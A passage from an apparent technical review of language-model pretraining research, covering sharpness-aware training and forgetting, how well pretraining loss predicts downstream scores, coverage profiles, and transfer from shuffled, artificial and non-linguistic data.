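This seems to contradict the experiments on artificial corpora, where longer training made models flatter and more useful. The results probably differ because those models had nothing left to learn, so only gradient noise moved them. OLMo-1B was still fitting finer details of web text. The measurements also differ, since fine-tuning changes the weights and probing doesn't, so a model that forgets more during fine-tuning may still have had excellent features before it.

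Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested flatness by intervening on it. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by Δ, and the gradient of the pre-training loss is close to zero, then

forgetting ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × curvature in the direction of Δ

Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM) is an optimiser that penalises sharp minima. At each step, it moves the weights a short way in a direction that increases the loss, then updates the original weights with the gradient from that point. In a test on models with 60 million parameters and 192 billion training tokens, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pre-training loss by about 0.1 for models trained with SAM and 0.5 for those trained with AdamW, at the same loss on the code. SAM also did better when the base models had equal pre-training loss, so its advantage didn't come just from optimising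 more slowly and stopping before the fragile stage.

Larger learning rates and a shorter learning-rate decay at the end of training had similar benefits, even where they made the base model worse. At a larger scale, the team continued training OLMo-2-1B for 50 billion tokens, with and without SAM. The SAM version initially scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2), but its score fell 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics and 40% less after its weights were rounded to 4 bits. For unknown reasons, SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on texts about music.

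The curvature in the direction of fine-tuning was indeed lower with SAM. But the formula usually overestimated forgetting, and the error grew with longer pre-training, so the formula works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction. These results are good evidence that flatness protects what a model has learned when its weights change, but weaker evidence for the claim about frozen features, which Watts and colleagues did not test.

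### How well loss predicts downstream scores

Loss can still be a useful guide when models are trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) studied how the loss on one dataset relates to the loss on others, including downstream tasks. The pre-training data determined the relation, while model size, optimiser settings, the tokenizer and even the architecture (Llama, a transformer, or Mamba, a state-space model) had little effect. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean that models trained on the same data with the same loss have the same capabilities, and relies on it to draw conclusions from models with as few as 4 million parameters.

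It is hard to predict a model's score on a particular task from its pre-training loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, went up and down, or had no clear trend. The text used to measure the loss also mattered. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, one training corpus looked better than another when the loss was measured on web text, but worse when it was measured on computer code.

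The two sets of findings are compatible. If the score on some task jumps at a certain loss, small models can't be used to predict it, but all models with that loss might still score alike. Mayilvahanan and colleagues would also expect the relation between loss and score to change in comparisons of different corpora. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compared 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed in their training objectives or data, among other things. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was misleading about which of two versions would do better after fine-tuning, perhaps because of the differences in data. Other measures from pre-training more than halved the errors.

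More telling exceptions come from models trained on the same data. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training. Models with lower loss usually reasoned better after fine-tuning. But in three of the five groups, some models had similar losses and different accuracies, and in three groups a model with a lower loss sometimes did worse. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared two transformers, each trained on 250 billion tokens. The one with 64 wide layers had a clearly lower training loss than the one with 256 narrow layers, but did slightly worse on downstream tasks.

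Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, tried to produce such a difference on purpose. Their idea is that a training corpus mixes many sources, each with its own best parameters, and that a model should generalise better if these optima lie close together. In a simple version, K sources have quadratic losses with the same curvature a, and their optima scatter around a common centre with variance σ². Training ends at the average of the K optima, and a new source drawn from the same population has an expected loss of

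training loss + aσ²/K

Two models can therefore have the same training loss but different losses on new text, if the sources' optima are closer together for one model and the other fits each source better at that source's optimum. Nexus takes small steps on several batches in sequence and uses their total as a single gradient, which favours parameters where the gradients of different batches agree.

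With 3 billion parameters, AdamW alone reached a pre-training loss of 1.606 and AdamW with Nexus reached 1.602, but their average scores on eight benchmarks were 37.1% and 40.3%. The largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the score rose from 44% to 59%. This gain disappeared with a different learning-rate schedule (60% for AdamW alone, 59% with Nexus), although the average still rose by 2.4 points. The explanation is less well supported than the result. The distance from the trained parameters to the nearest optimum for GSM8K shrank by less than 3%, and the gradients for GSM8K agreed slightly less with those for the training data than before.

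The same experiments also support using pre-training loss to predict transfer. Muon, a newer optimiser, reached a lower pre-training loss than AdamW, and its downstream losses lay on almost the same curve when plotted against pre-training loss. Switching between common optimisers therefore seems to change little besides the loss. The exceptions come from changing settings that affect the solution more than the loss.

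### Coverage instead of average loss

Two models with equal loss can also make different predictions, because loss is an average. Suppose every question has one right answer, which p* always gives. One model gives the right answer a probability of 37% on every question. Another gives it a probability of 100% on 90% of questions, but only 0.000045 on the rest. Both have an excess loss of 1 nat per answer. With a single attempt per question, the first model is right 37% of the time and the second 90%. If someone draws 100 answers per question and has a way to pick out a right one, the first model almost always succeeds, while the second still succeeds on only about 90% of questions.

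The coverage profile of Chen, Huang and colleagues is the fraction of responses from the data to which a model gives at most 1/N of their true probability. At N = 100, it is 0 for the first model and 0.1 for the second (lower is better). They prove that the profile determines, up to constants, how well one can do by drawing about N responses and keeping the best. Reinforcement learning probably needs something similar, since it can only reward right answers that the model produces, but the theory for it is less complete.

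This assumes that the training data contain good answers. If a tenth of the responses in the data are correct and the profile at N/10 is δ, the failure rate with about N samples is around 10δ.

Low loss does guarantee good coverage, but only weakly:

coverage profile at N ≤ (excess loss of the whole response) / (ln N − 1)

An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response, and lowering the bound to 0.1 would then take about 10⁴⁴ samples. In the graph-reasoning experiment mentioned earlier, the total excess loss grew in proportion to response length, but the coverage profile did not grow with length.

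A small example shows how coverage can be much better than the loss suggests. Suppose one response in a thousand is of a rare kind and the training set has 500 responses. There is a 61% chance that the training set contains none of the rare kind. In that case, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives the rare kind a probability of zero, and its excess loss is infinite. But its coverage profile is only 0.001, because it gives adequate probability to the other 999 responses in a thousand.

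The main theorem of Chen, Huang and colleagues generalises this. Each training response that a model makes N times too improbable lowers its log-likelihood by ln N compared with the true distribution, so a model that does this to many responses can't be the one that fits the data best. For a family of models with d adjustable parameters, the coverage profile after n training responses is at most about d/n, up to logarithmic factors, and this bound hardly depends on the length of the responses. The theorem assumes that the family contains the true distribution and that training finds the best fit. The team also proved that, in a simple class of models with fixed features, coverage under ordinary SGD can worsen in proportion to response length, and that rescaling the gradients to a similar size prevents this.

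Since the profile depends on the unknown p*, the paper proposes choosing among checkpoints by a kind of tournament. In the graph task, the tournament picked better models for repeated sampling than choosing the checkpoint with the lowest divergence did.

Coverage depends only on a model's predictions, so it can't explain why models with the same predictions have different features. The look-up table of exact probabilities has perfect coverage but gave the least accurate probes of the three.

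## Transfer from shuffled, artificial and non-linguistic data

Both families of accounts trace useful features to the content of the training text. The bound on classification loss gives no guarantee if the task's texts never occur in pre-training, and good prediction can't recover topics or verdicts from data that have none. Yet networks learn language tasks better after training on brackets, piano music or random strings of letters. These results are consistent with the theorems, which give sufficient but not necessary conditions for transfer. But they raise the possibility that ordinary text also helps for reasons the theorems leave out.

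Training on such data might teach a network computations it can reuse on text, such as copying an earlier token or keeping track of open brackets. It might only bring the weights to a scale that makes later training work better. Or the data might share abstract statistical patterns with language, such as a few very common tokens and many rare ones.

### Shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pre-trained a 125-million-parameter masked model on books and Wikipedia with the words shuffled within every sentence. They fine-tuned it on unshuffled examples of each task. For comparison, they pre-trained the same architecture on the original text and on words drawn at random according to their frequency in the corpus. The table shows accuracy on film-review sentiment (SST-2), on whether one sentence follows from another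 (MNLI), and on recognising paraphrases (PAWS).

| Pre-training data | SST-2 | MNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.5% |
| Shuffled sentences | 90.4% | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Random words | 83.2% | 71.9% | 58.6% |
| None | 82.0% | 65.7% | 56.6% |

Across the seven tasks scored by accuracy, shuffling the pre-training text lowered accuracy by an average of 3.3 points. Shuffled text gave about 85% of the improvement that the original text gave over no pre-training, and random words gave about 15%.

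We would expect most of this from the latent-variable accounts. If the words of a restaurant review are independent given the verdict, shuffling them doesn't change the probability of any review, so p* and the posterior stay the same. But drawing each word by its overall frequency makes p* equal to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) in every context, so a perfect predictor can ignore the context. Shuffling real sentences destroys their grammar but keeps the same words together, and these co-occurrences reflect topic and sentiment. Sentence completion also still works, since "great" is still more probable in a favourable sentence. The bound of Saunshi and colleagues doesn't help here, because a shuffled corpus contains so few natural sentences that the overlap coefficient γ is practically zero.

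Results from probes on the frozen last layer also fit this explanation. The probes identified a sentence's tense with 87.8% accuracy when the model had been trained on the original text, 87.9% when it had been trained on shuffled text and 68.5% when it had been trained on random words. Their accuracy at detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped was 81.8%, 58.4% and 57.4%, respectively. Sinha and colleagues also tested the models' predictions without a probe. Given a singular and a plural verb, the ordinary model gave the correct one a higher probability 91% of the time and the shuffled model 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

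The PAWS result is harder to explain. The sentence pairs in PAWS share most of their words, so the order often decides the answer, as with "flights from Oslo to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Oslo". The shuffled model must have learned to use word order during fine-tuning, and its score fell when the team also shuffled the fine-tuning examples. But the network without pre-training barely learned the task from the same fine-tuning examples. Pre-training on shuffled text evidently made word order easier to learn, although it provided almost no information about order, perhaps because the network had learned to compare words at different positions. PAWS may also contain shortcuts, as Sinha and colleagues mention.

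Another of their comparisons shows that co-occurrence isn't enough for every network. They trained a network without position information on the original text, and it scored only 83.2% on SST-2 and 57.2% on PAWS. A network that received positions, but was trained on text shuffled across the whole context window, did much better. The best possible predictions are the same for both, since neither can learn anything from order. The comparison is somewhat confounded, because the first network also had no position information during fine-tuning.

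### Music, code and brackets

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, also removed the shared words. They trained LSTMs on various kinds of sequences, froze the recurrent weights, trained only new word embeddings on Spanish, and measured perplexity on other Spanish text. The last column converts perplexity to loss and shows how much of the gap between random words and Spanish each kind of data closed.

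| First training data | Perplexity on Spanish | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 493 | 0% |
| Piano music | 256 | 29% |
| Nested brackets | 171 | 47% |
| Pairs of tokens, not nested | 170 | 47% |
| Java code without comments | 139 | 56% |
| English | 85 | 78% |
| Spanish, with a different numbering of the words | 52 | 100% |

Since the recurrent weights never changed after the first stage, the gain can't come from making those weights easier to train. Word frequencies also explain little of the gain. Training first on random words with equal frequencies gave a perplexity of 514, hardly worse than training on random words with Spanish frequencies.

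The unnested pairs are the most informative case. They have the same word frequencies as the random baseline, but every token occurs a second time, at a distance drawn from the distances between grammatically related words in Spanish. To predict the second occurrence, the network has to retain the first. Nested brackets, which don't copy the Spanish distances, worked equally well, so neither those distances nor nesting seems essential. In both cases, the network must identify an earlier token that is still unpaired.

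The shares may be too high, because the baseline is unusually poor. In a sequence of independent random words, earlier words don't help predict later ones, so training doesn't push an LSTM to retain information about them and may even push it to discard that information. An untrained LSTM could have been a better baseline. The experiment also measures only how well the models predict Spanish, not whether their features help with other tasks.

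### Copying nonsense

For summarisation, copying is an obvious candidate for what transfers. Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, made nonsense documents by drawing each "word" independently and with equal probability from 5,000 three-letter strings. They wrote programs for 21 operations that people use when summarising, such as copying the first sentence or every sentence with a certain keyword. They trained a small T5 model (an encoder-decoder transformer from Google) on 100,000 nonsense documents and their "summaries", then fine-tuned it on real documents and summaries.

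On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and on reports of basketball games, pre-training on the nonsense gave an average of 95% of the improvement over random weights that ordinary T5 pre-training gave. ROUGE-1, the measure used, counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one. On two benchmarks with much shorter summaries, pre-training on the nonsense gave only 37% of the improvement.

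Two controls suggest that copying matters most for the news articles. Pre-training the model to put a document's shuffled sentences back in order, a task from earlier work, raised ROUGE-1 from 9.9 to 28.6. When Krishna and colleagues had the model output only the sentence numbers in the correct order, so that it no longer had to copy the sentences, the score was 7.2. They also tried an older architecture with a built-in copying mechanism, which scored 29.7 without pre-training and only 29.8 after pre-training on nonsense documents.

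The gain on basketball reports needs a different explanation, because it appeared even when the input contained nothing to copy or compute with. One task gave the model the first half of a nonsense document and asked for the second half, which was independent of the first. Training on this task didn't help with news articles, but it raised the score on basketball reports from 4.0 to 33.7, close to the 37.5 of ordinary T5. The model may have learned to write long outputs divided into sentences, or its weights may have become easier to train.

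### Better starting weights

In *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, Wu, Li and Liang (2022) tested how much of the benefit of pre-training remains when only the scale of the weights is kept. They used the same small T5 on six tasks, including reading comprehension, translating Java into C#, and predicting which chemicals react to form a given product. The table shows the average share that was achieved of ordinary T5 pre-training's improvement over random weights.

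| Starting point | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| 10,000 steps on Wikipedia | 77% |
| LIME (rules for substituting symbols) | 67% |
| Deleting repeated tokens | 65% |
| Nested brackets | 49% |
| Copying the input | 46% |
| New random weights with the means and spreads of a trained model's | 39% |
| One changed value before each attention layer | 21% |

For the second-to-last row, the team took a model trained to delete repeated tokens and replaced each of its weight matrices with random numbers with the same mean and standard deviation. This erases any computation the model has learned, yet the randomized model kept more than half of the benefit. The same treatment of the copying model kept 97% of the benefit on a task of turning spoken-style requests into commands.

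The last row changes only the factor that rescales the input to each attention layer. Its default in T5 is 1.0, but pre-training on artificial data had lowered it below 0.4 in most layers. Each self-attention score is the product of two vectors that both scale with this factor. Starting it at 0.2 instead of 1.0 makes the scores 25 times smaller, so the network initially spreads its attention more evenly. Much of what looked like transfer in T5 therefore came from correcting a poor default. The share could be even larger, because Wu and colleagues tried only a few ways of choosing the starting weights.

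Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, got a different result with a similar control. They trained tiny GPT-style transformers on simple generated sequences and then on algorithmic tasks. In one task, the model reads 30 marker-value pairs and must recall the value for a given marker. Training on sequences of brackets first raised accuracy on this task from 11% to 98%. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer, which preserves their scale, removed the gain on every task except sorting. Adding noise to the weights also reduced the gains, and shuffling the generated sequences before training removed most of the gains.

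Jiang and colleagues had noticed that the useful attention heads each concentrated on a few tokens. A penalty that forced this concentration on an untrained model didn't reproduce the benefit, so the heads had to attend to the right tokens. These results are strong evidence for reusable computations in recall tasks. But the team ran the controls only on algorithmic tasks, so these controls don't show how much of the benefit for real text comes from the scale of the weights. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that the gains on text do depend on the comparison model's initialisation.

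### Artificial data before real text

Current work mostly uses artificial data as a short first stage, often called pre-pretraining, followed by ordinary training on text. Because the model eventually sees plenty of text, the experiments now measure what artificial data add to training on text, or how much they reduce the amount of text needed.

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 30 million tokens of brackets and then on ordinary web text. The brackets came in many types and could cross, as in ([)]. The model needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that a model trained only on text reached after 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

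The controls used smaller models. Training first on random strings made the later loss on text worse, so updating the weights beforehand is not enough to help. Other sequences matched the bracket data's frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples but broke the rule for matching brackets. These worked less well than real bracket sequences, though matching the frequencies of longer groups helped more. Sequences made of a string and its exact copy did not lower the loss. This is surprising if copying is what transfers, but Hu and colleagues cite theoretical results suggesting that transformers have trouble learning this language in a way that generalizes to all lengths.

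To look for reuse inside the network, they identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After training on text, the model predicted text better with only those heads than with the other half or a random half. The model was therefore using the bracket heads to process language, although this doesn't show that they caused the saving.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on grids of cells that change step by step, as in Conway's Game of Life. A small random neural network sets a new rule for each sequence, so the model has to infer the rule from the earlier steps. These rules resemble the hidden sources that Xie and colleagues used to explain in-context learning. The grids share no sources with text, but the skill of inferring a source from context might transfer to text.

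A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 164 million tokens of this data and then on 98 billion tokens of web text had a perplexity about 6% lower than one that skipped the first stage, which corresponds to a loss about 0.06 nats lower. The improvement held throughout training. After the first stage, the model had 22 times as many attention heads that look for earlier occurrences of the current token as a model with random weights. The first stage also helped more than a control that imitated only simple statistics of trained weights.

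Some of the results favour the explanation that transfer comes from statistics shared by the training data and the target. The automata that helped most with web text compressed to no less than half their original size, and web text compresses to 60–70%. Those that helped most with code compressed to 30–40%, close to the 32% for code itself. The match is suggestive, but the test compared only these two targets, and compressibility is a crude measure of similarity.

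The studies disagree about where in the network the useful structure is. Lee and colleagues found that resetting the attention layers did the most damage, and that keeping the MLPs, the other main layers, hurt performance on web text. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026), which trains transformers on music first, also attributes the benefit to the attention weights. But when Jiang and colleagues used tasks such as deleting duplicates, transferring only the MLPs worked best for natural language, while transferring only attention worked best for pure code. Which computation is useful may depend on the artificial data as well as on the target.

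Later studies are less favourable. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated the bracket experiment in six European languages and found that training on brackets first doesn't always help. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, models lost the skills they had gained from artificial data when training switched to text. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training preserved those skills but didn't significantly lower the loss on text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared brackets with tasks that have no grammar, and concluded that the benefit persists in larger models but isn't a head start on grammar.

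A lower loss also doesn't always bring better features. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) found that training first on music, artificial grammars or cellular automata always lowered the loss on text compared with starting from random weights, but didn't consistently improve scores on linguistic tests. Lee and colleagues found gains on reasoning tasks, though some were small. For example, the share of school mathematics problems solved, with 32 attempts each, rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

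### Replacing a single circuit

The most direct way to test whether a computation is reusable is to move it by hand. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Survives the Reset* with an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, if a text has mentioned "Marie Curie", the circuit predicts "Curie" after the next "Marie", and it can do this without having learned anything about either word.

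The team trained a model on natural language, then reset its tokenizer, embeddings and output layer and trained it on text again. After 30 million words, it was well ahead of a model that started from random weights. Transplanting only the induction circuit into a random model gave about 80% of this advantage, while randomizing the circuit's weights in the pre-trained model removed almost all of the advantage. A circuit they built by hand, without any information about language, provided the full advantage. This early gain, at least, doesn't depend on the general scale of the pre-trained weights or the content of the text used in the first round of training.

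In the same setting, natural language gave a much larger advantage than brackets, but Hu and colleagues had found that brackets were the better first stage. Fittschen and colleagues measured the advantage early in training, which may explain part of the difference. They also found that such benefits can disappear with longer training, presumably because a model that starts without the circuit eventually learns it from text.

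### What real text adds

Learning about topics, sentiments and word meanings may explain the improvements that artificial data fail to provide. In the experiments with small T5 models, ordinary pre-training raised exact answers on reading comprehension from 17% to 78%, while pre-training on deleting duplicates raised them to 48%. For summaries of film reviews, using Wikipedia text instead of nonsense in the same 21 operations raised ROUGE-1 from 15.7 to 19.2.

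But content can't account for all of the remainder. In Wu and colleagues' chemistry task, the inputs and outputs are molecules, so knowing the topic or sentiment of a text doesn't help to choose the right ones. Yet pretraining on ordinary text raised accuracy from 39.2% to 43.1%, while the best artificial task raised it only to 41.1%. Evidently, models also learn general computations from real text, sometimes better than from data designed for that purpose.

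Training first on artificial data lowers the final loss only slightly when a model has plenty of text. Jiang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 6.6 billion tokens of web text, and the artificial first stage lowered the final perplexity from 28.8 to 27.3. That is a reduction in loss of about 0.05 nats, whereas training on the text lowered the loss by more than 7 nats relative to a uniform guess. The first stage still let the model reach the same loss with 66% of the text. A network can thus learn some useful computations without text, but it learns almost everything about which words follow which from text.
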